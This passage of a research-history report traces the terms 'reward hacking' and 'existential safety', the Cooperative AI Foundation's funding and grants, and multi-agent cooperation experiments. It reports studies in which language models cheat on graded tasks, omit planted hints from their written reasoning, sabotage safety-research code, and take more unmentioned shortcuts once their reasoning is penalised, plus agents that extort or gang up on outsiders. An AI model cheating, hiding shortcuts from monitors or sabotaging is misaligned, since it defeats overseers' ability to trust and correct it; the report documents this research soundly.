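Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a looser definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). It starts from existing behaviour, such as ordinary human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward tend to rise and fall together. For example, higher average speed usually means shorter commutes. A proxy is hackable if an agent that maximises it earns less true reward than the existing behaviour does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition to prove that a repaired reward function can't be hacked, a guarantee that the stricter definition rarely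 allows.

Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, to their knowledge, the first peer-reviewed paper devoted to reward hacking had appeared that year, six years after *Concrete Problems*. In that paper, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt built proxies by hand for nine settings, and agents hacked five of them. Steinhardt had co-written *Concrete Problems*, which asked for experiments that induce reward hacking, so this is a fairly direct case of an author carrying out the agenda.

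The link between *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and Skalse and colleagues is looser. Their paper cites the boat race but not the agenda, although David Krueger, one of its four authors, had commented on the agenda in 2016. The term "reward hacking" was not settled either, since a conference copy of their paper is titled *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*.

### Training too hard against a reward model

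When people train a language model on human feedback, the proxy is the reward model. Researchers already knew that too much training against it makes answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

Human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on 90% of those labels and used them to improve a language model, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the small reward model selects the one it scores highest.

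Let *d* be the distance between the improved model's answers and the original's. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another.) The gold score then follows

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*) for best-of-*n* sampling, and

*R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

Roughly, *α* sets how quickly the answers improve, and *β* sets how strongly the reward model's mistakes worsen them. With made-up values of *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.2, the gold score under best-of-*n* sampling is 0.8 at a distance of 1, peaks at 1.25 at a distance of 2.5, and returns to zero at 5. The small reward model's own score keeps rising, so someone who watched only that score would miss the decline.

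Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, a distance of about 2.4. It still fitted when they tested it on up to 60,000 answers, a distance of about 3.2, which is a much better test than fitting a curve to existing results.

Larger reward models had a smaller *β*, so heavy optimisation did less damage. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues suspect that most of the damage occurs when answers become unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers after extra length has stopped improving them. The experiment does not include the errors of human judges, who sometimes choose answers that only look right, because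 the gold model's choices were correct by definition.

This work fits two of the causes on the 2016 list, learned reward functions and Goodhart's law. Schulman co-wrote that list, but Gao and colleagues do not cite *Concrete Problems*. They call overoptimisation a special case of "specification gaming (also known as reward hacking)" and trace it to earlier work on Goodhart's law. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), which studies how much optimisation a given amount of preference data allows, traces the concern to the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1960 and to DeepMind's 2017 paper.

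The missing citations are only weak evidence that the agenda had no influence, because people stop citing the source of a phrase once it is well known. But anyone who trained reward models at OpenAI would have run into overoptimisation anyway, so the agenda probably supplied only one of the names for the problem.

### Language models that cheat on tests

Reward hacking became a routine concern when companies began training language models on many tasks graded by a program, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. A model can sometimes pass the tests with code that doesn't solve the problem.

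Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) has a section on reward hacking. The researchers trained models on questions with planted hints that pointed to wrong answers, and rewarded the wrong answers. The models learned to choose the wrong answers more than 99% of the time, but in most settings they mentioned the hint in their written reasoning less than 2% of the time.

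In Anthropic's *From Shortcuts to Sabotage* (November 2025), researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those methods worked. Once it learned to cheat, it also behaved worse elsewhere, and in one test it tried to sabotage code for safety research 12% of the time. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but the other bad behaviour mostly did not appear.

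A later Anthropic study found a narrower effect. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude in August 2026 on the worst training tasks they could find. The resulting model, "Hacker Opus", cheated on graded tasks in general but, like the ordinary version, refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. It complied only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible. The two studies leave it uncertain how far cheating spreads to other behaviour.

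Both teams saw reward hacking as a possible cause of other faults. Concrete Problems in AI Safety had warned in 2016 that an agent with an easy way to get reward would not be inclined to stop, but it did not suggest that cheating on one task could change the agent's behaviour on others.

Google's October 2026 finding is closer to their original concern. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent over the run, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number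 of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the model was taking about four times as many unmentioned shortcuts by the end of the run.

In a comparable run without this exposure, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, so the penalty probably caused the drop. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any released model. Still, the result is reward hacking in the sense *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* used in 2016. The designers wanted fewer shortcuts but penalized mentions of them, and the model learned to mention them less. According to a passage from the report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google avoids training directly against the systems that monitor its models' reasoning.

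The security startup Gray Swan has released a "Reward Hacking Benchmark" with 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports cheating rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, with several other companies' models in double figures. The benchmark resembles the "trip wires" suggested in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which are weaknesses that designers plant to catch an agent willing to exploit them. The paper also warned that a capable agent might recognise a trip wire and avoid it, so low rates are hard to interpret. TechRadar calls reward hacking a "self-gratification exploit", which describes wireheading better than cheating on a test.

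| Work | Name for the problem | Connection with *Concrete Problems* |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2016) | Misspecified reward function | Amodei co-wrote both |
| Google DeepMind (2020) | Specification gaming | Krakovna had commented on the agenda |
| Skalse and colleagues (2022) | Reward hacking, or reward gaming | Krueger had commented on the agenda |
| Gao and colleagues (2022) | Overoptimisation | Schulman co-wrote both |
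| Anthropic (2025) | Reward hacking | Amodei runs the company |
| Google (2026) | Both reward hacking and specification gaming | No clear link |

### The vocabulary of 2020

Critch wanted new terms partly because, as "AI safety" spread, some people began to use it too narrowly. In the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Critch credited Amodei, along with a separate agenda by Stuart Russell and others, with making it normal for computer scientists to talk about safety, and called this a huge accomplishment. But people who feared human extinction then began to say "AI safety" when they meant preventing extinction. Critch had often heard people claim that navigation for self-driving cars "is not really AI safety".

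The term "existential safety" was meant to remove the confusion. It has had some success, mainly at the Future of Life Institute, which published the interview. The institute set up fellowships in "AI existential safety" in 2021, and its *AI Safety Index* grades companies under the heading "existential safety".

The institute may well have taken the wording from Critch, since its interviewer, Lucas Perry, had discussed the term with him at length the year before. But anyone who knew the phrases "existential risk" and "AI safety" could have combined them. The term's meaning also varied from the start. During the interview, Perry summed up existential safety as including a thriving civilisation, and Critch replied that it should refer only to preserving existence.

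One listener, the blogger jbkjr, adopted the whole vocabulary. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, which jbkjr posted in October 2020, recommended existential safety, delegation and prepotence, ARCHES's word for an AI's power to transform the Earth unstoppably. The new terms led jbkjr to give up the assumption that solving alignment would prevent a catastrophe. The blogger had never seen anyone question it on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for safety researchers. ARCHES therefore introduced jbkjr to a problem as well as new words. But this is only one enthusiastic reader, writing soon after hearing the interview.

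"Prepotence" seems to have stayed mostly within discussions of ARCHES. The terms in its delegation scheme competed with "multi-agent", which computer scientists already used, and "multipolar", which Bostrom had used for a world with several powerful AI systems. Critch also used "multipolar" in the interview and in the title of a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*.

Another phrase from the interview, "societal-scale risk", has reached far more people. In 2023 hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside "other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The statement's use of the phrase may have come from a source other than the interview.

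The spread of "cooperative AI" is easier to explain. The Cooperative AI Foundation took the term as its name, so its grant applicants have a reason to use it.

### Visible failures or influential users

People may adopt a word when they can see what it describes in their own systems. Reward hacking is easy to see in the boat going in circles, but nobody can demonstrate a prepotent system, and by definition it would be too late to stop one. The timing fits this explanation, since "reward hacking" became common only when language models began to cheat on graded tasks. Amodei and Schulman were both at leading laboratories from 2016 on, yet in 2022 Skalse and colleagues still wrote that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice.

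Influential users also clearly help a term spread. "Existential safety" became the name of a fellowship because a funder chose it, even though nobody has observed human extinction. Multi/multi delegation is easy to observe, since companies now run large numbers of AI agents for different customers, but no major laboratory or funder has adopted the phrase.

"Reward hacking" and "specification gaming" describe the same visible failures, and each term had a leading laboratory behind it, so neither visibility nor institutional backing explains why "reward hacking" became more common. It may be easier to remember because it is shorter. The visibility of a failure probably determined when researchers needed a word for it, while laboratories and funders had more influence over which word they used, but half a dozen terms are too few to test this properly.

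## Money and an organisation behind cooperative AI

Of the three agendas, only *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* has a foundation devoted to its subject. In May 2021, twenty weeks after the paper came out, its lead author and others announced that a Swiss nonprofit had promised $15 million to a new charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF). The Centre for the Governance of AI claims that the paper resulted in the foundation, and the order of events fits that claim. But the same few people took part at every step, and twenty weeks is a short time for a donor to read a paper, agree on trustees and commit that much money.

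### From a draft to a charity

Dafoe and colleagues had a first draft by August 2019. On 4 June 2020 they began sending a short statement to people who might help organise a workshop, and on 1 September they published it on a new website named after the field. The statement did not mention a foundation or a donor. It was already a small version of the agenda, covering understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. It called for training environments where agents need cooperative skills and can learn them, and warned about collusion and coercion.

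Dafoe and three other authors of the paper helped organise the workshop, held at the NeurIPS conference in December 2020. The other organisers included Dario Amodei, the first author of *Concrete Problems*; Gillian Hadfield, who studies law and economics; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; and Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory. Dafoe, Amodei, Hadfield and Horvitz became four of the foundation's five founding trustees, and Conitzer's grant is the first on its list.

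On 4 May 2021 the journal *Nature* published a comment titled "Cooperative AI: Machines must learn to find common ground", which Dafoe wrote with Hadfield, Horvitz and three of the paper's other authors. It presented the proposal to scientists outside computing, whom the paper was also meant to attract, and announced the Cooperative AI Foundation. An early page on the foundation's website described the charity as "forthcoming" and listed five prospective trustees. The foundation became a company on 30 June 2021, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION (13485176)*, and a registered charity in December 2022, according to OpenCharities' *Cooperative Ai Foundation*.

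### One donor under three names

The $15 million came from the Center for Emerging Risk Research. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* (2023) names the donor as Polaris Ventures, with a commitment of £8.95 million over four years. The foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024) names it as Macroscopic Ventures, with $11.4 million over four years, which is about the same amount at the exchange rate of the time. All three names refer to the same organisation, and EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* confirms this for the first and last. The rest of the $15 million may have arrived earlier or may still be due.

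This donor supplied about 99% of the foundation's income in 2023. If the donor stopped giving, researchers in cooperative AI would lose the main funder named after their field.

The donor explained its motives only briefly in public. On the foundation's early page, the donor described itself as a nonprofit that supports research on improving the quality of life of future generations and said it supported the foundation's mission, but it did not mention the paper.

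Ruairi Donnelly, the fifth founding trustee, left the board on 6 June 2025, and Jesse Clifton, a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures, joined the same day. Clifton had written an agenda on conflict between AI systems for the Center on Long-Term Risk before *Open Problems* came out. So at least one person now at the donor did not come to the subject through *Open Problems*, but Clifton took that job later, which makes this weak evidence of what the donor was thinking in 2021.

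The paper's authors have become more prominent in the Cooperative AI Foundation over time. Dafoe was the only one on the first board, which he chaired until Hadfield took over in May 2025. Thore Graepel, another author, joined in October 2025. Amodei had resigned that March. The foundation lists Joel Leibo, Edward Hughes and Kate Larson as advisers, so five of the eight authors now have a formal role.

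### Did the money follow the paper?

There is good evidence that *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* shaped the Cooperative AI Foundation. The foundation's early mission statement refers readers to the paper and the *Nature* comment for details. In the paper, Dafoe and colleagues asked which abilities help people cooperate more than they help people coerce each other. For example, a legal contract binds both sides, while a device that lets one side commit alone can also make a threat credible. One of the foundation's main principles, "differential progress", addresses this question by favouring research on abilities that help cooperation more than coercion.

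The dates also make it less likely that a donor commissioned the agenda. The first draft was 21 months old when the foundation became public, and the paper's acknowledgements list many people but no funder.

On the other hand, the donor must have been in discussions with the group before May 2021, and perhaps before the paper came out in December, because setting up a charity with five trustees usually takes months. Open Problems in Cooperative AI thanks Hadfield and Horvitz and says the conversation will continue on the workshop's website, which later became the foundation's. The authors clearly planned more than a paper, whether or not they had a donor in mind.

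None of these documents records when the donor was first approached. Most likely, the workshop, the paper, the comment and the foundation were successive steps in one project, and the donor joined along the way. If so, the paper's main contribution was to make the project easy to fund. A donor who wanted to support this research in 2019 would have had to find suitable researchers one at a time. By 2021 the field had a name, a definition and a group of well-known people willing to supervise the spending.

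### What the grants paid for

A Cooperative AI Foundation list updated in December 2024 included twelve grants worth about $2.72 million, £176,370 and €172,000, or roughly $3.1 million in total.

| Recipients | Amount | Subject | Closest part of *Open Problems* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conitzer, Carnegie Mellon | $500,000 | A new laboratory for the theory of cooperation between machines | Several |
| Foerster and Schroeder de Witt, Oxford | £166,370 | Agents that allow for how others learn | Understanding |
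| Hadfield-Menell, MIT | $134,175 | The Melting Pot contest | Training environments |
| Khan, University College London | £10,000 | Agents that influence how opponents learn | Understanding |
| Halpern, Cornell | $123,682 | Defining and signalling intentions | Understanding, communication |
| Barfuss, Bonn | €172,000 | When large groups of agents learn to cooperate unprompted | Several |
| Gerstgrasser and Parkes, Harvard | $140,000 | A leader that commits to a strategy to get others to cooperate | Commitment |
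| Procaccia, Harvard | $233,264 | Combining the preferences of many people | Institutions |
| Gerstenberg and Sadigh, Stanford | $500,000 | How people judge whether an agent helped or hindered | Understanding |
| Jaques and Levine, Washington and Berkeley | $450,000 | Negotiation and deception by language models | Communication |
| Chakraborty and Wellman, Michigan | $347,424 | Measuring how cooperative an agent is | Training environments |
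| Kleiman-Weiner, Washington | $293,574 | How norms emerge among self-interested agents | Institutions |

The total is approximate, partly because the foundation's records differ. For example, the list has $123,682 for the Cornell project, while the 2023 accounts have £194,277 for Cornell, nearly twice as much.

The foundation has made at least one grant for each of the four abilities in the paper, but this is weak evidence that the paper influenced the research. The abilities are so broad that almost any study of several agents would fit one of them. Some recipients had also worked on these problems for years, such as Jakob Foerster, who in 2017 helped introduce a method for agents to account for each other's learning. The foundation rightly asks whether work is likely to happen without its support, but neither it nor the applicant can answer with much confidence.

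Conitzer's grant is the clearest case of new activity. It helped to start the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon, which runs workshops, online seminars and a visitor programme. But Conitzer was already part of the group, having helped to organise the 2020 workshop. Conitzer, Foerster and Natasha Jaques now advise the foundation.

By July 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation had published details of five more grants, which brought the total to about $3.7 million. It had made another four that year but had not yet published their details. One of the five unusually closely matches a question in Open Problems in Cooperative AI, which asked whether researchers could build tests of an AI agent's tendency to coerce others. Sophia Hatz, who studies peace and conflict at Uppsala University, received 639,830 Swedish kronor, a little under $70,000, to find practical ways of measuring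 AI systems' coercive abilities. Another grant paid the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute to study what interactions between AI agents could mean for international security. These two grants are the best signs that the foundation has reached the social scientists whom Dafoe and colleagues wanted to involve.

A lack of money does not seem to have held the foundation back. In 2024 it received just over 350 applications for research grants and funded three, for a total of £657,000. It had expected to commit up to £1.57 million to research that year if it received enough good proposals. Its grants totalled only £1.03 million, including £278,142 for doctoral fellowships and some smaller payments. It ended the year with £2.72 million in hand, although its policy requires a reserve of only about £150,000.

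The foundation funded fewer than one application in a hundred, so many researchers wanted the money but few proposed what it wanted to fund. It responded by describing its scope more precisely, asking only the best applicants for a full proposal, and adding a track for early-career researchers. The agenda's four broad headings may have made this mismatch worse, because researchers could easily present almost any multi-agent project as cooperative AI.

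### Drawing in new researchers

The foundation also tries to bring newcomers into the field. About 50 people attended its first summer school in 2023, and 46 attended the second in 2024, most of them students who had just started a doctorate or hoped to start one. It held further schools in 2025 and 2026. In a survey after the 2024 school, 74% of attendees said it had made them more motivated to pursue a career in cooperative AI. Many were probably keen already, since they had chosen to spend four days on the subject, and the survey can't show how many stayed in the field.

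In the autumn of 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation opened a fellowship for doctoral students. It chose 16 fellows for 2025 and gave eight of them full funding, while the others received benefits such as invitations to events. The foundation's accounts record 150 applications, but *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* gives the number as 177. The higher number is probably the full count, because *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 240 applications for the next round and calls this a rise of 35%, whereas the rise from 150 would have been 60%.

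For 2026 the foundation chose 14 fellows. The highest-ranked, called scholars, can receive up to $40,000 a year towards living expenses for up to three years. The foundation says the scholars ranked in the top 1% of applicants, which would mean two or three people.

In their published profiles, six of the 16 fellows for 2025 name a supervisor whose work the foundation has funded, including two in Conitzer's laboratory. Three of the 14 fellows for 2026 do so. The grants may have built research groups that then attracted good students, or the money and the students may both have gone to groups that were already the strongest. In 2026 the foundation also supported a research fellowship in South Africa, together with two other funds.

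Contests reached more people for less money. In 2023, the foundation ran one at NeurIPS with MIT and Google DeepMind, using Melting Pot, a set of simulated worlds in which several agents learn together. It drew 672 entries from 117 teams competing for $10,000 in prizes. The Concordia contest in 2024 used text-based worlds instead, similar to tabletop role-playing games, and drew 878 entries from 197 participants. Leibo, who co-wrote Open Problems in Cooperative AI, had helped to build the software for both contests. The entry counts overstate how many researchers took part, since Melting Pot teams submitted nearly six entries each on average.

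The foundation reviewed its first years in an impact report. In *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, Tilli (2025) acknowledges that the foundation's work usually takes years to have a measurable effect and that many of its research projects were unfinished. The report therefore focuses on the foundation's activities and why they might be expected to help. This is reasonable for a young charity, but it means that the foundation's claim of promising early signs rests mostly on attendance, applications and surveys of people at its own events.

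One of those signs comes from policy, where the foundation took part in drafting the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It says that later drafts included most of the passages it had proposed on risks from many interacting systems. That would be a more direct effect than a seminar or a survey, but it comes from the foundation's own staff, and the code was still unfinished at the end of 2024.

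### A larger call in 2026

In June 2026 the foundation joined four larger partners in offering up to $10 million for research on safety when many AI agents interact. The partners were Google DeepMind, Google.org (Google's charitable arm), Schmidt Sciences (a philanthropic organisation) and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, a British government funding agency). If they spend it all, they will give out a little over three times the total of the twelve grants on the 2024 list.

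Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) explains the reasoning. Developers mostly test one AI model at a time, but millions of agents from different organisations may soon negotiate and trade with each other. A group of agents can behave in ways that tests of each one would miss. The call covers four areas:

- realistic and repeatable test environments, such as virtual marketplaces;
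- the science of agent networks, including how groups acquire new abilities and how they fail;
- the systems that agents would use to prove their identity, build a reputation and make commitments;
- ways to monitor large numbers of agents in use and to limit the harm they do together.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* sets out the conditions for funding. Researchers could apply for up to $300,000 for a pilot or focused study, or between $300,000 and $1 million for a more ambitious project, with both types lasting one or two years. Companies may take part but can't lead a project, and applicants need to show why commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem. Schmidt Sciences, which manages the applications, limits overheads to 10% on the projects it funds. It normally pays for one year at a time, and funding for a second year depends on progress.

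The partners name three of their own papers as inspiration for the call. Google DeepMind's *Distributional AGI Safety* considers the possibility that very capable AI will emerge from a network of specialised systems rather than a single system. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* argues for infrastructure that would let agents make secure contracts without an intermediary. The foundation's *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes failures that arise only when agents interact, such as collusion. *Open Problems* and ARCHES appear further down, in a list of thirteen earlier works that goes back to a 1986 book by Marvin Minsky.

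*Open Problems* therefore influenced the call mostly through the foundation that followed it. The foundation's staff worked on some of the paper's ideas and wrote a report that larger funders then used. But Google DeepMind had its own reasons to act by 2026, because companies were deploying large numbers of agents and seven of the paper's eight authors had been at DeepMind in 2020. It might well have funded this kind of research without the foundation.

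Applications closed on 8 August 2026, and the partners expected to announce the awards in the autumn. No awards had appeared on the Cooperative AI Foundation's blog by 9 September.

The 2026 call is also narrower than the agenda. Besides self-driving cars, Dafoe and colleagues gave the example of governments that have to share data and supplies to prepare for a pandemic, even when each is tempted to keep its own. They hoped AI could help people with problems like this. All four areas of the call concern the behaviour of AI agents, so a researcher who wanted to build tools for those governments would probably have to look elsewhere for money.

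## What cooperative AI research produced after 2020

Of the four abilities in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, understanding has received the most experimental work since 2020. Researchers have built agents that predict and influence each other, and tests of how well agents cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Much of the work on understanding began before Dafoe and colleagues wrote their agenda. Work on communication grew once language models let agents use natural language. Commitment and institutions have had some good individual studies, but no test that many teams use.

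### A game with mixed motives

Many of these experiments build on the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect. The table shows A's points first, then B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **A defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

A and B each gain a point by defecting, whatever the other does. If both defect for this reason, each gets −2 instead of the −1 they would have got by both cooperating. Their motives are mixed because they agree that mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection, but each would most like to be the only one who defects.

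One player could solve the problem by making a binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other does. Repeating the game can also solve it. A player using "tit-for-tat" cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, a player who always defects gets 0 once and −2 nine times, a total of −18, while a player who always cooperates gets −10.

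### Agents that shape each other's learning

Two ordinary reinforcement learning agents usually learn to defect in the repeated game, because each treats the other as a fixed part of its environment. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced an agent that takes the other's learning into account. The method is called LOLA, and the general approach is called opponent shaping.

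Let *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ be the settings that determine how each agent plays, and let *V*₁(*θ*₁, *θ*₂) be the total reward that agent 1 can expect. An ordinary agent adjusts *θ*₁ to increase *V*₁(*θ*₁, *θ*₂). A LOLA agent adjusts it to increase

*V*₁(*θ*₁, *θ*₂ + Δ*θ*₂), where Δ*θ*₂ = *η* · ∂*V*₂(*θ*₁, *θ*₂)/∂*θ*₂.

Here Δ*θ*₂ is the change agent 2 is about to make as it learns, and *η* is the size of its learning step. Agent 1 can influence this change through its own play. If agent 1 answers defection with defection, agent 2 earns less by defecting, so its next step moves it towards cooperation, which benefits agent 1.

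Across 50 training runs, pairs of ordinary agents averaged −1.98 points per round, which indicates almost constant defection. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06. Foerster and colleagues put the probability of tit-for-tat at 81.0% for the LOLA agents and 20.8% for the ordinary agents. Nobody had programmed the strategy in, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that its appearance surprised the researchers.

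LOLA worked less well under realistic conditions. In the earlier runs, each agent could see the other's exact settings, which a real competitor would hide. Foerster and colleagues also tested a game in which a red agent and a blue agent collect coins, and each loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of its colour. About 80% of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour when they could see each other's settings. When they had to infer the settings from behaviour, this fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% expected from agents that ignore colour.

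*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removed the need for access to the other agent's internals. Its method, M-FOS, treats each repeated game as a single move in a longer game. The other agent learns a little after each of these moves, and M-FOS trains on the reward from the whole sequence. It can therefore plan for the other agent's long-term development, while LOLA accounts for only one learning step.

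M-FOS used this ability to exploit others. Against an ordinary learner it averaged −0.51 points per round, while the learner averaged −2.14, less than it would get from constant mutual defection. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that M-FOS first plays tit-for-tat until the learner cooperates consistently, then switches between defection and a form of extortion in which the learner still does best by cooperating but M-FOS takes most of the gain. Two M-FOS agents that trained together did cooperate with each other.

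These results bear on the hypothesis of Dafoe and colleagues that large gains in cooperative ability do more good than harm if they are widely shared. Both agents did well when they could shape each other, but when only one could, the outcome depended on how skilled it was at shaping. An ordinary learner scored −1.54 against LOLA, better than its −1.99 against another ordinary learner, but M-FOS left it worse off. A two-player game is much simpler than an economy, but these results suggest that the hypothesis depends on the gains being widely shared.

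### Melting Pot and the problem of strangers

Agents that train together can develop habits that work only within their own group. DeepMind's Melting Pot tests for this by introducing unfamiliar partners. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) compare the problem to one facing a self-driving car company, which can't know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority or most of the traffic.

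In Clean Up, one of their 21 game worlds, seven players earn rewards by picking berries. A nearby river slowly fills with dirt, which stops the berries growing. Somebody has to clean it, but cleaning earns nothing, so each player does better by leaving the job to the others.

A test has three steps:

1. A research team trains a group of agents in the game world, by any method and for as long as it likes.
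2. The testers put some of these agents into the same world with "background" agents that the group has never met. In Clean Up, for example, one background agent cleans only when others are cleaning.
3. The agents play without any further learning, and the testers record the average reward of the agents under test. They leave the background agents' rewards out of the average.

The trained agents are the majority in some tests, where they have to cope with a few unfamiliar agents, and the minority in others, where they have to fit in. In a third kind of test, copies of a single agent take every place, which shows what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent.

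The testers then convert the average reward *R* to a scale from 0 to 1:

score = (*R* − *R*ₗₒᵥᵥ) / (*R*ₕᵢ − *R*ₗₒᵥᵥ),

where *R*ₗₒᵥᵥ and *R*ₕᵢ are the results of the worst and best agents on that test. The worst is often an agent that acts at random, and the best is often an "exploiter" that trained on the test itself. Suppose two trained agents earn 60 and 40 in Clean Up, a random agent would earn 10 and an exploiter 90. The average is 50, so the score is (50 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 0.5.

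Leibo and colleagues tried three standard algorithms on more than 80 tests. They also trained "prosocial" agents, which shared their rewards equally. Overall, the prosocial agents did worse than the selfish ones. In some games they had learned only to cooperate, because everyone they trained with did so, and defectors among the unfamiliar agents in the tests took advantage of them. But in Clean Up, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random. To do well across the suite, an agent would have to be generous in some situations and not in others. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to over 50 worlds and over 250 tests.

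### What the 2023 contest rewarded

The Cooperative AI Foundation helped run a contest in 2023 that used four of these worlds and 51 tests that entrants had not seen. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report in *Melting Pot Contest* that eight of the 23 teams in the final beat the best earlier algorithm, which they count as progress. Several of those eight teams used learning agents.

However, the winning team wrote a separate set of rules for each world instead of using agents that learned. The rules included ways to tell the team's own agents from strangers and to avoid places where other agents could attack. The team repeatedly adjusted the rules based on how they performed. The top two teams did very well in a few worlds and badly in others.

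High-scoring agents also tended to leave the background agents badly off. In one recording, two agents from the same team killed the only stranger and then shared its territory peacefully. The organisers had defined cooperative intelligence as achieving one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, but their ranking counted only the rewards of each team's own agents, so it made sense for those agents to gang up on an outsider.

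Leibo and colleagues foresaw part of this problem in 2021. They suggested also measuring how the background agents fared, and compared harming those agents to the side effects discussed in *Concrete Problems*. The contest organisers measured this afterwards but did not use it in the ranking. They admit they had expected learning agents not to exploit the gap and had not allowed for handwritten rules.

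*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the entries, using a statistical model to estimate each one's abilities from its results on tests that made different demands. The top entries were more likely to score well on tests that required no cooperation, and some lower-ranked entries seemed better at cooperating. Several of these researchers had worked on the contest, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate its faults. Their results make the contest better evidence of how hard it is to measure cooperation than of how well agents can cooperate.

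### Language models share a lake

Language models let researchers study agents that negotiate in ordinary words. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Giorgio Piatti, Zhijing Jin and colleagues introduced GovSim, a set of simulations in which agents share a limited resource. In one, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose how much to catch and then discuss the results. The remaining fish double each month, up to the lake's limit.

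The agents can each take 10 tons every month indefinitely, because the 50 tons left will grow back to 100. If each takes 15, only 25 tons remain. These grow to 50, and the same catch would empty the lake in the second month.

Most models exhausted the resource. Even the best model sustained it for the full twelve months in fewer than 54% of runs. The agents did worse when they couldn't talk to each other, and better when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone did the same. That prompt resembles the Melting Pot test in which copies of one agent fill every place. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their failure rate is weak evidence about the latest ones. The benefit of talking still supports the agenda's emphasis on communication.

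The 2024 Concordia contest applied the Melting Pot approach to language models. Agents describe their intended actions in words, and another language model, the game master, decides what happens. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports that the contest tested whether agents could find mutual gains with unfamiliar partners. The scenarios ranged from bargaining to collective action, and the agents had particular trouble persuading others or enforcing norms. The agenda places norm enforcement under institutions, which researchers had studied less.

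### Uneven work on the four abilities

Melting Pot tests understanding and, to some extent, informal institutions such as conventions. It does not cover language, and in 2021 Leibo and colleagues named communication as the largest category of existing research they had left out. GovSim, Concordia and Cicero filled some of this gap. In 2022 Cicero, Meta's system for playing the board game Diplomacy, negotiated with people in ordinary language and scored more than twice the human average.

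Work on commitment has been scarcer. In *Get It in Writing* (2023), Phillip Christoffersen, Andreas Haupt and Dylan Hadfield-Menell let learning agents sign binding contracts to transfer rewards to each other, for example as a penalty for polluting. Such contracts are almost exactly the kind of device Dafoe and colleagues asked for, and they made cooperation worthwhile in several simulated dilemmas. But something has to enforce the contracts, and in real life that is often the hardest part.

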